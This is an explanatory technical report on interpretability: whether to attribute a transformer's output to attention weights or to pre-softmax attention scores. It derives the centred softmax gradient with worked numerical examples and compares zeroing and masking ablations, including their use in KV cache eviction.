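# Attributing to Attention Weights or to Attention Scores: Which Side of the Softmax to Differentiate

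## What are attention scores and attention weights, and what is it to attribute an output to them?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector of numbers for each token, and uses attention to move information between these vectors. Each layer contains attention heads that do this in parallel. At any position in the text, a head gives each token a number called the attention score. It then converts the scores into attention weights, which add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the tokens' contents. Attributing an output to the tokens means measuring how much each one contributed to it. Within a head, this can be measured at the score or at the weight.

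Suppose one head in a film-review classifier processes the sentence "The plot dragged". The scores are 0 for "The", 1.10 for "plot" and 1.79 for "dragged", and the corresponding weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Suppose also that the content of each token is a single number, its evidence that the review is negative, and that these numbers are 0, 1 and 4. The head's output is then 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.7. For simplicity, assume this is also the classifier's output.

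The credit "plot" gets depends on whether we change its weight or its score. Raising its weight from 0.30 to 0.31, with the other two weights fixed, raises the output from 2.70 to 2.71. Raising its score by 0.1 instead lowers the output to about 2.65, because most of the weight "plot" gains comes from "dragged", which is stronger evidence. Both calculations are correct, but "plot" counts as evidence for a negative verdict in the first and against it in the second.

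### From scores to output

The paper that introduced the transformer, by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), *Attention Is All You Need*, describes a head in terms of three kinds of vector, all of which come from multiplying the tokens' current vectors by learned matrices. The position that gathers information has a *query*. Every token it can draw on has a *key*, which serves for matching against the query, and a *value* $v_j$, which holds the content to pass along. The score of token $j$ is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length $d$:

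$$z_j = \frac{\text{query} \cdot \text{key}_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The softmax function turns the scores into weights,

$$a_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

$$o = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

In the example, the three exponentials are 1, 3 and 6, so the weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. An exponential is always positive, so every token with a finite score gets a positive weight. A token gets a weight of exactly zero only if its score is minus infinity. Vaswani and colleagues set scores to minus infinity to stop a position from drawing on tokens that come later in the text. They divide the dot products by $\sqrt{d}$ because they suspected that large ones would push the softmax into regions where its gradient is extremely small. They were concerned with training, but small gradients are just as much of a problem for anyone who wants to use gradients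 as explanations.

This report uses "attention scores" for the inputs to the softmax and "attention weights" for its outputs, as in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025). Many papers use the terms more loosely. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020), for example, uses "attention score" for the number after the softmax, so a reader comparing papers has to check the formula rather than rely on the name.

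These models also have a second softmax, at the output. The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a number, its logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. A classifier does the same with its classes. Below, "the softmax" always means the one inside attention, which divides a head's attention among the input tokens. The output to explain, $y$, is usually a logit. One can explain a probability instead, but then the derivative also involves the logits of all the other answers, and when the model is already 99.9% sure of its answer, a small change to any token will hardly change the probability.

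### Where a head looks and what it carries

In an attention head, queries and keys determine which tokens the head draws on, and values determine what it carries over from them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats these as separable operations and shows an odd consequence. Suppose a head draws on an earlier "keep" and so makes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely. The query-key step depends only on "keep" together with "in" or "at", and the value step depends only on "keep" together with "mind" or "bay". Because no part of the head depends on all three words at once, it must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

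An input token can therefore influence the output through its value or through its key, which affects its score and hence its weight. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives the exact gradient for a one-layer sentiment classifier, and for each head the gradient has one term for each of these routes. The effect of changing a score or a weight still depends on the values, because the head averages them.

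### Gradients, and how to check them

Attention weights alone do not explain an output, although they are easy to extract and there is one per token. A weight is never negative, as Lopardo and colleagues note, so it cannot show that a token counted against the prediction. A token can also have a large weight even though later layers cancel its contribution. Bastings and Filippova add that the weights belong to one point in the computation, and by then a token's vector may already contain information from its neighbours. An attribution has to account for what the rest of the network does with the head's output.

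The cheapest way to do that is with a gradient, the rate at which $y$ changes when one quantity changes very slightly. The *weight gradient* of token $j$ is

$$g_j = \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

with all other weights held fixed. For "The plot dragged" the weight gradients are 0, 1 and 4, the same as the values, because there $y$ is the head's output itself. In a real model later layers stand in between, and $g_j$ reflects both the value and the use those layers make of it. The average of the weight gradients, with the attention weights as the weighting, is the *mean gradient* $\bar g = \sum_k a_k g_k$, here 2.7. The *score gradient* is $\partial y / \partial z_j$, which works out at $a_j(g_j - \bar g)$, or −0.51 for "plot". One run of the network forwards and one backwards gives all of these numbers for all tokens at once.

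A gradient measures how sensitive an output is to an input, which is different from how much the input contributes to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments. Over ten years, the first grows by a factor of 1.05 and the second by a factor of 10. These factors are the gradients, and they are useful for deciding where to put the next dollar. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives these contributions, so the method is called *gradient times input*.

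In an attention head, the "input" can be the weight or the score. *Attention-times-gradient* is $a_j g_j$. For the three tokens, it is 0, 0.3 and 2.4, which sum to the output, 2.7. Researchers often draw it as a heat map, but the more familiar attention heat maps show only the weights $a_j$. *Score-times-gradient* is $z_j a_j (g_j - \bar g)$, which is about −0.56 for "plot".

The main weakness of gradients is that they are local, and multiplying them by the input does not fix this. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives a simple example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and so is the gradient times the input, even though setting the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

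*Ablation* detects this. It means removing a part, running the model again and measuring how much the output changes. Ancona and colleagues set one input feature at a time to zero. This is slow because every feature needs its own run, so researchers often compute attributions with gradients and use ablation to check them. An attribution passes the check if removing the tokens it ranks highest changes the output most.

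The property under test is *faithfulness*, meaning how well an attribution matches what happens when somebody changes the model or its input. It does not depend on whether the explanation looks sensible to a person, which Bastings and Filippova call plausibility. The two are easy to confuse, and Ancona and colleagues warn that people who judge attribution maps by eye tend to favour the maps that match their own expectations over those that match the network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a yes-or-no standard of faithfulness may be unrealistically high, and that it is more useful to speak of degrees.

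Ablation is also an imperfect test. Removing a word may leave a sentence unlike anything in the training data, and the output can then drop because the input is unusual, even if the word was unimportant. With attention, there are also two ways to remove a token. *Zeroing* sets its weight to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged, while *masking* removes it before the softmax, so the other weights grow and still sum to 1. An attribution that agrees with one of these may disagree with the other.

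Much of this would not matter if the whole model were linear. Ancona and colleagues prove that for a linear model, gradient times input, removal by setting to zero, and the other methods they compare all give identical answers. In the film-review example, everything after the weights is linear, but the softmax is not. How far the softmax departs from linear behavior depends on how the head spreads its attention.

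### Saturated and diffuse heads

Suppose a head gives five tokens weights of 0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The head is *saturated* at that position, meaning that nearly all its attention is on one token and a small change to any of the scores will barely alter the weights. With weights of 0.25, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15, it is *diffuse*. The usual measure of how widely attention is spread is the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_j a_j \ln a_j$. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) divides this entropy by its largest possible value, so that it ranges from about 0, when one token has all the weight, to about 1, when all tokens have equal weight. This normalized entropy is 0.14 for the saturated example and 0.99 for the diffuse one.

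Real models have both saturated and diffuse heads. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) describes a head that, when the current token is a question word, puts on average 98.5% of its attention on the question mark. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) reports that some heads in the language model BERT typically give no single word more than 10%, so their output is roughly an average over the whole sentence. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) lists three heads in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, whose entropy stays below 0.06 on all of 11 tasks, and four whose entropy stays above 0.5. The labels apply to a head at a particular position, since a head that is saturated at a question word may well be diffuse two words later.

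### Weights that cannot move alone

Attention weights sum to one, so if the weight on "plot" rises by 0.01, the weights on the other tokens must fall by 0.01 in total. The weight gradient, however, measures the effect of raising the weight on "plot" while holding the others fixed. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.31 this way would give weights of 0.1, 0.31 and 0.6, which sum to 1.01, and a softmax could not produce these from any scores. The score gradient avoids this problem because any score can change by itself. But a higher score for "plot" takes weight from all the other tokens, so the credit for "plot" also depends on what they contain.

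Statisticians have the same problem with any data that consist of shares of a whole, such as the minerals in a rock or the bacteria in a gut. Anyone who knows all the shares but one also knows the last. Lundborg and Pfister (2023), in *Perturbation-based Effect Measures for Compositional Data*, conclude that it is meaningless to measure a share's importance by what it adds once the others are known. Ordinary partial derivatives have the same problem because they evaluate the function at points where the shares no longer add up to one, as *Supervised Learning and Model Analysis with Compositional Data* (2022) observes. Lundborg and Pfister propose stating in advance how every share changes when one of them does. One of their methods multiplies a single share by slightly more than one and then rescales all the shares to the old total. Raising an attention score does exactly this to the weights,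 because it multiplies one exponential by a constant and the softmax divides by the new sum.

A researcher can, however, overwrite a single head's attention weights with 0.1, 0.31 and 0.6, run the remaining layers as usual, and read off an output of 2.71, even though the weights add up to 1.01. The same test is impossible for gut bacteria, because a gut whose bacteria add up to 101% does not exist and no data can reveal what it would be like. Bastings and Filippova report an argument by Grimsley and colleagues that attention cannot be a causal explanation, because nobody can intervene on it and keep everything else the same. That seems too strong for the weights of a single head. The weight gradient therefore has a definite meaning, but it concerns a pattern of attention that the head could never produce by itself.

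## How does the gradient on the weights differ from the gradient on the scores?

The weight gradient and the score gradient differ by one step of the chain rule, the step through the softmax. Working out that step gives an exact formula for the difference between them and shows when they will have opposite signs, as they did for "plot".

A second example keeps the arithmetic simple. A head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their weight gradients are 2, 1 and −1. More weight on the first or second token would raise the output, and more weight on the third would lower it. The mean gradient is

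$$\bar g = 0.5 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 1.1$$

### Going back through the softmax

Write $Z$ for the sum of all the exponentials, so that $a_k = e^{z_k}/Z$. A change in the score $z_j$ always changes $Z$, but it changes the numerator only for token $j$ itself. There are therefore two cases. For token $j$, the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial z_j} = \frac{e^{z_j} Z - e^{z_j} e^{z_j}}{Z^2} = a_j(1 - a_j)$$

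For any other token $k$, the numerator stays constant and only $Z$ grows:

$$\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial z_j} = -\frac{e^{z_k} e^{z_j}}{Z^2} = -a_k a_j$$

Both cases fit in one line with the symbol $\delta_{jk}$, which is 1 when $j = k$ and 0 otherwise:

$$\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial z_j} = a_k(\delta_{jk} - a_j)$$

In the example, raising the second token's score by 0.1 raises its weight by about 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.021. The other two tokens lose that 0.021 between them, in proportion to their current weights. The first loses 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.015 and the third loses 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006.

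The output depends on $z_j$ through all the weights, so the chain rule adds up one term for each:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j} = \sum_k g_k \, a_k(\delta_{jk} - a_j) = a_j g_j - a_j \sum_k a_k g_k = a_j(g_j - \bar g)$$

The $\delta_{jk}$ part picks out the single term $a_j g_j$, and the other part subtracts $a_j$ times the mean gradient. To get the score gradient, one therefore subtracts the mean gradient from the token's weight gradient and multiplies the difference by the token's weight.

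| Token | Weight $a_j$ | Weight gradient $g_j$ | Attention-times-gradient $a_j g_j$ | Score gradient $a_j(g_j - \bar g)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.03 |
| Third | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.42 |

In some papers, the formula has an extra constant in front. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) covers the same two cases for a softmax that divides every score by a temperature $\tau$ before the exponential, which multiplies the result by $1/\tau$. Katz and Wolf (2024), in *Reversed Attention*, have a factor of one over the square root of the number of entries in the query vector, because they differentiate with respect to the dot product before it is scaled. With 64 entries, this factor makes every number eight times smaller but doesn't change signs or rankings within a head.

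### Each token against its competitors

Because the weights sum to one, $g_j$ equals $\sum_k a_k g_j$. Substituting this into the formula turns the comparison with an average into a set of comparisons with individual tokens:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j} = a_j \sum_k a_k (g_j - g_k)$$

Edin and colleagues work with this pairwise form. Each term represents moving a little attention from token $k$ to token $j$, which changes the output by $g_j - g_k$ per unit moved. The term for $k = j$ is zero. A token with a larger weight loses more attention, so the factor $a_k$ makes the comparison with that token count for more.

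In the example, the gradient on the second token's weight is 1 lower than the first token's and 2 higher than the third's. Multiplying these differences by the first and third tokens' weights, 0.5 and 0.2, and adding the results gives −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1. Multiplying that sum by the second token's own weight of 0.3 gives a gradient of −0.03 on its score.

So the second token's gradient changes sign even though the token helps the output. It helps less than the average token does, and raising its score would draw attention mostly from the first token, which helps more. The same was true of "plot", which had a weight gradient of 1 against a mean of 2.7.

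Attention-times-gradient has the sign of $g_j$, and the score gradient has the sign of $g_j - \bar g$, so the two disagree exactly when $g_j$ lies between zero and $\bar g$. If the mean gradient is positive, they disagree on the mildly helpful tokens. If it is negative, they disagree on the mildly harmful ones, which the score gradient credits positively because they are less harmful than average. Flipping all three signs in the example makes the second token's attention-times-gradient −0.3 and its score gradient +0.03.

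A token's score gradient can also change sign when only the other tokens' weight gradients change. Suppose the first token's weight gradient were 1.5 instead of 2, with everything else as before. The mean gradient would fall to 0.85, and the second token's score gradient would become 0.3 × (1 − 0.85) = +0.045, while its attention-times-gradient would stay at 0.3. A negative score gradient therefore means that the token is worth less to the answer than the head's current mixture of tokens, not that it counts against the answer.

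The order of importance can change as well. By absolute size, attention-times-gradient ranks the three tokens first, second, third, with values of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2. The score gradient ranks them first, third, second, with the third token (0.42) almost as important as the first (0.45). Lowering the third token's score would shift attention to two better tokens, so the model is quite sensitive to that score even though the token has the smallest weight.

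One can also compare token $j$ with the average of the *other* tokens only. Write $\bar g_{-j}$ for the attention-weighted average of the weight gradients with token $j$ left out. Then

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j} = a_j(1 - a_j)(g_j - \bar g_{-j})$$

This rearrangement is this report's own and follows from the pairwise form because the other weights sum to $1 - a_j$. For the second token, $\bar g_{-j}$ is 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and 0.3 × 0.7 × (1 − 1.14) again gives −0.03. The form separates two reasons for a small score gradient: either the token is about as useful as its competitors, or its weight is so close to 0 or 1 that changing its score barely changes the weight, as is usual in a saturated head.

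### What the two attributions add up to

The score gradients in the table sum to zero: 0.45 − 0.03 − 0.42 = 0. This holds for every head at every position, because

$$\sum_j a_j(g_j - \bar g) = \sum_j a_j g_j - \bar g \sum_j a_j = \bar g - \bar g = 0$$

Adding the same number to every score multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels in the division by $Z$. The weights and the output stay the same, so the gradients on the scores must sum to zero. Unless they are all zero, at least one token must have a negative gradient, even in a head where every token helps.

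The property is useful for checking code because a sum well away from zero means that the backward pass is not the true derivative of a softmax. *Pretraining Transformers with Quantized Softmax in Attention* (2026) measured the sum while training language models of 124 million parameters with an approximate softmax. With the full derivative, the typical sum was about 0.0000000055, which is rounding error. Cutting part of the derivative out of the backward pass raised it to about 0.25. A milder alteration left a sum of 0.0018, and that model still trained almost as well as the unaltered one. Training can apparently tolerate a small violation, but an attribution meant to show the effect of changing a score can tolerate less.

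Attention-times-gradient has a different total. By the definition of the mean gradient,

$$\sum_j a_j g_j = \bar g$$

and in the example 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1. There is a second way to reach this number. Let $u$ be the gradient of the explained output with respect to the head's output vector $o$. The weight $a_j$ affects $o$ only through the term $a_j v_j$, so $g_j$ is the dot product $u \cdot v_j$, and

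$$\bar g = \sum_k a_k (u \cdot v_k) = u \cdot \sum_k a_k v_k = u \cdot o$$

The mean gradient is thus gradient times input for the head's whole output, and attention-times-gradient divides that amount among the tokens. The same identity saves memory in *FlashAttention* (2022), a method for computing attention quickly on graphics processors. The method has to subtract the mean gradient during training, and it computes that mean as the dot product of two short vectors, $u$ and $o$, rather than summing over a row as long as the text. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) still computes the mean this way with four-bit arithmetic.

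This total equals $y$ in the film-review example, but it need not when later layers follow the head. In that case, it is a local estimate of what the head contributes at this position. Score gradients describe a contrast between tokens and don't divide up an amount, so it makes no sense to quote one as a percentage of their total.

Backpropagating through the softmax loses only one number, the attention-weighted mean $\bar g$ of the weight gradients. Dividing each score gradient by its attention weight gives $g_j - \bar g$ for every token, which determines all the differences between the weight gradients. But $\bar g$ itself cannot be recovered from the weights and the score gradients.

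### The attention map inside the heat map

Rearranging the centred formula shows where that missing number goes:

$$a_j g_j = a_j(g_j - \bar g) + a_j \bar g$$

The first term on the right is the score gradient. The second is the raw attention weight multiplied by $\bar g$, which is the same for every token. An attention-times-gradient heat map is therefore the score gradient plus the attention map scaled by the mean gradient. *FlashAttention* contains the same identity, rearranged to get the score gradient by subtracting the scaled attention map from attention times gradient.

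| Token | Score gradient | Scaled attention copy $a_j \bar g$ | Attention-times-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| Second | −0.03 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| Third | −0.42 | 0.22 | −0.2 |
| Sum | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The second token's positive credit comes entirely from the copy. For the third token the copy hides about half of a strong negative value.

How much of a heat map is copy depends on how the mean gradient compares with the spread of the weight gradients around it. A natural measure of the spread is the attention-weighted variance, $\sigma^2 = \sum_j a_j (g_j - \bar g)^2$, and the usual identity for a variance gives

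$$\sum_j a_j g_j^2 = \sigma^2 + \bar g^2$$

The left side is the average squared weight gradient. On the right, the first term comes from the score gradients and the second from the copy. The copy dominates when $|\bar g|$ is much larger than $\sigma$; using the identity to test for this is this report's own suggestion. In the example, $\sigma$ is 1.14 and $\bar g$ is 1.1, so the two parts are about equal. Both numbers come from the same backward pass as the heat map and take almost no extra compute.

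Suppose another head has the same attention weights, but weight gradients of 12, 11 and 9. The differences between tokens are as before, so the score gradients are still 0.45, −0.03 and −0.42. The mean gradient is now 11.1, nearly ten times $\sigma$. Attention-times-gradient is 6.0, 3.3 and 1.8, while the scaled attention map alone is 5.55, 3.33 and 2.22. A reader of this heat map would learn little beyond the attention weights themselves. If the weight gradients are instead 2, −2 and −2, their mean is zero, so the scaled attention map is zero, and attention-times-gradient and the score gradients are both 1.0, −0.6 and −0.4.

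The copy of the attention map tends to dominate when the tokens' contents affect the explained output in similar ways. *Mean Mode Screaming* (2026), a study of diffusion transformers with 1,000 layers, proves the limiting case. If all the value vectors are identical, all the weight gradients are equal and every score gradient is exactly zero. No training signal then reaches the queries and keys through that head, although the value vectors can still receive one. The heat map would then be the attention map multiplied by a constant. A saturated head usually comes close to the same result because one token has almost all the weight, so the mean gradient is almost equal to that token's own gradient.

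The mean gradient can also be near zero or negative. If $\bar g$ is negative, the copy is an attention map with its sign flipped, and the tokens with the most attention are pushed furthest towards negative credit. The mean gradient differs across heads and positions, so a heat map that averages several heads contains several attention maps with different multipliers, and some of these maps may cancel each other.

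Katz and Wolf plotted the score gradient directly for GPT-2, which leaves the copy out. They gave the small version of the model the prompt "Cherry tomato is a type of" and set "tomato" as the desired next word. In one head, the first token, a line break, has the highest attention, but on the row for "of" the score gradient pulls the query mostly towards the key of "tomato" and away from the key of the line break. Across all heads and layers, they saw no apparent correlation between the size of a head's attention map and the size of its score-gradient map. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, they picked the head with the largest score gradients for a prompt that mentions Italy and France and ends "I visited the city of". With "Florence" as the target, the gradient pushes towards more attention to "Italy" and less to "France".

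These maps are signed and sparse, and easier to read than the attention maps beside them. But Katz and Wolf say the tomato example shows how training would push the head toward a different role, which is not necessarily what the head does now. The same caution applies to any score gradient read as an explanation. A large value on "tomato" means that more attention there would help, but it does not establish that the head's current attention to "tomato" produced the answer.

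### The same formula from other directions

Several recent papers derive the centred form for their own purposes. They use different names for it and sometimes opposite signs, so recognising the shared form makes them easier to read. Their agreement isn't a reason to prefer scores to weights, because any correct derivative through a softmax must have this form.

*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) studies how training shapes attention. It differentiates the loss, which training tries to reduce, so a token with a positive score gradient does more harm than average. Training subtracts the gradient, which lowers the scores of such tokens and raises the scores of better ones. In the paper's analysis, this creates a feedback loop. A token that serves a query better than average gets more of that query's attention. The token's value vector then receives more of the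 query's error signal and changes to serve the query even better.

They call the centred difference, with its sign reversed, an "advantage", which in reinforcement learning means how much better an action is than the average of what the learner currently does. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* identifies the formula with REINFORCE, a learning rule that tries actions at random and makes the rewarding ones more likely. Users of REINFORCE often subtract the average reward to make the estimates less noisy. The formulas have the same form, but attention has no sampling noise to reduce, because a head averages over all tokens instead of picking one at random. Subtracting the average is optional in REINFORCE, but in attention it follows from the weights having to sum to one. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) also proves the identity, as a lemma in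 a study of how transformers encode word order.

Work on attribution reaches the formula by following an answer's logit backwards. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, start from the direction that raises the logit and trace it back through each head along separate query, key and value paths. For the query and key paths they obtain

$$a_j (v_j - o) \cdot u$$

in the notation used here, where $o$ is the head's output. Since $u \cdot v_j$ is $g_j$ and $u \cdot o$ is $\bar g$, this is the score gradient again. It also gives the formula a geometric meaning. A token gets positive credit if its value vector lies further along the useful direction than the mixture the head already produces. The value path has no such subtraction, because along it they hold the attention weights fixed.

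*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) applies the softmax derivative to a different target, attributing a single attention weight to the components that produced the scores. The same kind of subtraction means that a component gets credit for raising one token's score only to the extent that it raises that score more than the attention-weighted average of the others, so a component that raises every token's score equally gets no credit.

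Layer-wise relevance propagation is a family of methods that start with the output's value and pass it back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs of each layer as "relevance". Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extended it to attention. If $R_j$ is the relevance that arrives at the weight of token $j$, their rule gives the token's score

$$z_j \left( R_j - a_j \sum_k R_k \right)$$

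The bracket subtracts the attention map scaled by the total relevance. If the arriving relevance is attention times gradient, then $R_j = a_j g_j$, the total is $\bar g$, and the rule becomes $z_j a_j (g_j - \bar g)$, which is score times gradient. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves this equivalence in the other direction, deriving the AttnLRP rule from gradient times input on both sides of the softmax. The equivalence covers only the softmax step. AttnLRP's final attributions generally differ from those of plain gradient times input because it departs from the ordinary gradient at other steps. For example, where the head multiplies weights by values, AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the two.

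## What change to the attention does each attribution predict?

In the running example, the second token has an attention-times-gradient of 0.3 and a score gradient of −0.03. Each number correctly predicts the result of a different experiment on the head. Besides zeroing the token's weight or masking the token before the softmax, one can *nudge* the token by changing its score slightly and letting the softmax adjust all the weights.

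Assume for now that the explained output is linear in the head's output, so $y = u \cdot o$ with a fixed vector $u$. The weight gradients $g_k = u \cdot v_k$ then do not depend on the attention weights, and $y = \sum_k a_k g_k = \bar g$, which is 1.1 in the example.

### Three formulas

Zeroing token $j$ deletes one term from that sum and touches nothing else, so the output loses exactly

$$a_j g_j$$

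This is attention-times-gradient. The prediction is exact even though zeroing is a large change, because a linear function has the same slope everywhere.

Masking also changes the other weights. Taking $e^{z_j}$ out of the softmax's denominator $Z$ leaves $Z(1 - a_j)$, so every other weight grows by a factor of $1/(1 - a_j)$. The other tokens contributed $\bar g - a_j g_j$ before, and the output is now that amount times the same factor. The loss is

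$$\bar g - \frac{\bar g - a_j g_j}{1 - a_j} = \frac{a_j (g_j - \bar g)}{1 - a_j}$$

or the score gradient divided by $1 - a_j$.

The output after masking is also the average weight gradient of the other tokens, with their weights rescaled to sum to one. Call it $m$; it is the $\bar g_{-j}$ of the previous section. Since $\bar g = a_j g_j + (1 - a_j) m$, the masking cost simplifies to

$$a_j (g_j - m)$$

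Zeroing therefore removes the token without replacing it, while masking also shifts its attention to the other tokens. The two effects differ by $a_j m$, the contribution from that shifted attention.

For a small change in the score of token $j$, the output changes by the score gradient, $a_j(1 - a_j)(g_j - m)$, per unit of score. The proportions among the other tokens stay the same, so $m$ is constant and the output, $m + a_j(g_j - m)$, changes linearly with $a_j$. Masking also leaves $m$ constant but reduces $a_j$ to zero, so it lowers the output by $a_j(g_j - m)$, which is $1/(1 - a_j)$ times the score gradient. At a weight of 0.01 this factor is 1.01, so the two are nearly equal. At 0.5 it is 2, and at 0.96 it is 25.

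| Token | Loss from zeroing | Loss from masking | Gain per unit of score, for a small nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Second | 0.3 | −0.043 | −0.03 |
| Third | −0.2 | −0.525 | −0.42 |

If the values are single numbers, 2, 1 and −1, and the head's output is $y$ itself, the effect of masking the second token can be calculated directly. The other two weights change from 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.714 and 0.286, so the output becomes 0.714 × 2 − 0.286 × 1 = 1.143. Although the token contributes 0.3 to the original output, masking it raises the output by 0.043.

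Score-times-gradient gives a linear estimate of the effect of another change, setting the score to zero. A token with a score of zero stays in the average because its exponential is one.

When several tokens are removed at once, the drop in output is the sum of their separate drops if they are zeroed, but not if they are masked. Masking the second and third tokens together leaves only the first, so the output rises by 0.9 to 2 (a drop of −0.9), whereas the separate drops sum to −0.568. The joint drop from masking is the sum of the tokens' score gradients divided by one minus their total weight: (−0.03 − 0.42)/0.5 = −0.9.

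### The same formulas in memory management

Engineers have derived the masking formula for a practical reason. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a "KV cache", which grows with the text, and some systems save memory by deleting the tokens that matter least. Deleting a token from the cache is masking it for good. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, prove that this shifts the head's output by

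$$\frac{a_j}{1 - a_j}(o - v_j)$$

and they give the version for groups as well. Taking the dot product with $u$ and reversing the sign, to turn a shift into a loss, gives the masking cost above. *PeekKV* (2026) contains a step-by-step proof of the factor $1/(1 - a_j)$. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) draws the practical lesson that a token matters only if it gets real attention and its value differs from what the head already outputs.

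Su, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *LongFlow*, also start from the exact change but assume that deleting the token leaves the softmax's denominator unchanged. Under this assumption, masking the token subtracts $a_j v_j$ from the output, just as zeroing its weight does. They prove that the error is at most $2Va_j/(1 - a_j)$, where $V$ is the length of the longest value vector, and conclude that the approximation is highly accurate for tokens that receive little attention.

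The absolute error does shrink with the attention weight, but the quantity being approximated shrinks at the same rate. The gap between the two costs is $a_j m$, so halving a small weight roughly halves the zeroing cost, the masking cost and the gap. Two tokens with weights of 0.001 can still come out in the wrong order, or with the wrong sign. This may not matter much for a cache, since LongFlow only has to find tokens whose loss does little harm, and it kept most of the models' accuracy while compressing the cache by 80%. For attribution, however, zeroing and masking are not interchangeable just because the attention weights are small.

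### Which removal is the fair test?

The usual objection to zeroing is that it gives the later layers inputs unlike any that occurred in training. With the second token zeroed, the remaining weights sum to 0.7, and the head's output typically shrinks. In a saturated head, zeroing the main token leaves weights that sum to almost zero. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, rescaled the remaining weights in their tests for this reason.

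Researchers who remove whole components of a model have the same worry. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component's output. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), zeroing 71–95% of the connections between components left models of 410 million parameters or more with under 0.4% accuracy on the task. Replacing the same connections with their average values left accuracies of 14% to 68% across the models tested. Zeroing one token in one head is a far milder change, so this warning applies more to tests that delete many tokens in sequence than to single deletions.

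A small output from a head can be normal. Many heads in language models put most of their attention on a "sink", often the first token of the text, whose value vector is very short. Such a head routinely outputs close to nothing, and the model's later layers received many small outputs during training.

Zeroing is meant to isolate one token's contribution. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues that deleting the token from the input fails to do this because the deletion also alters queries and keys, which changes the attention pattern. The paper proposes keeping every attention weight and replacing the token's value vector with zeros. Within a head, this is the same as zeroing the token's weight, because the product $a_j v_j$ is zero either way.

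Masking keeps the head's output within its normal range, since the result is still an average of value vectors with weights that sum to one. But it also measures the effect of moving the masked token's weight to the other tokens. Masking the third token in the example improves the output by 0.525, of which 0.2 comes from losing the token's harmful content and 0.325 comes from giving its weight to two better tokens.

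This matters for a common experiment called attention knockout, which sets chosen scores to minus infinity to test whether information travels along a particular route. *Back to the Question* (2026) uses it in layers 9–17 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, to test whether irrelevant images cause wrong answers. It counts how many wrong answers become right. If blocking an irrelevant image corrects an answer, the image's content may have misled the model, or the image may have taken up attention that would otherwise have gone to the relevant image. Zeroing the same weights would help distinguish these explanations.

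No experiment can remove a token while keeping the other weights fixed and the total at one, so each experiment in effect replaces $v_j$ with some vector $r$ and leaves the weight $a_j$ in place. The loss is then $a_j(g_j - u \cdot r)$. Zeroing sets $r$ to the zero vector, and masking sets it to the average value of the other tokens. One could also use the average value over many texts, as researchers often do for whole components. Which choice is fair depends on the question. Zeroing measures what the token's content added to the head's output, while masking is the better test of whether the head would have done as well without access to the token.

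### When later layers are nonlinear

In a real model, $y$ is not a linear function of one head's output, so the weight gradients change when that output changes. The score gradient is still exact in the limit of a small nudge to the score, but the formulas for zeroing and masking become estimates that are less accurate the larger the removed weight is.

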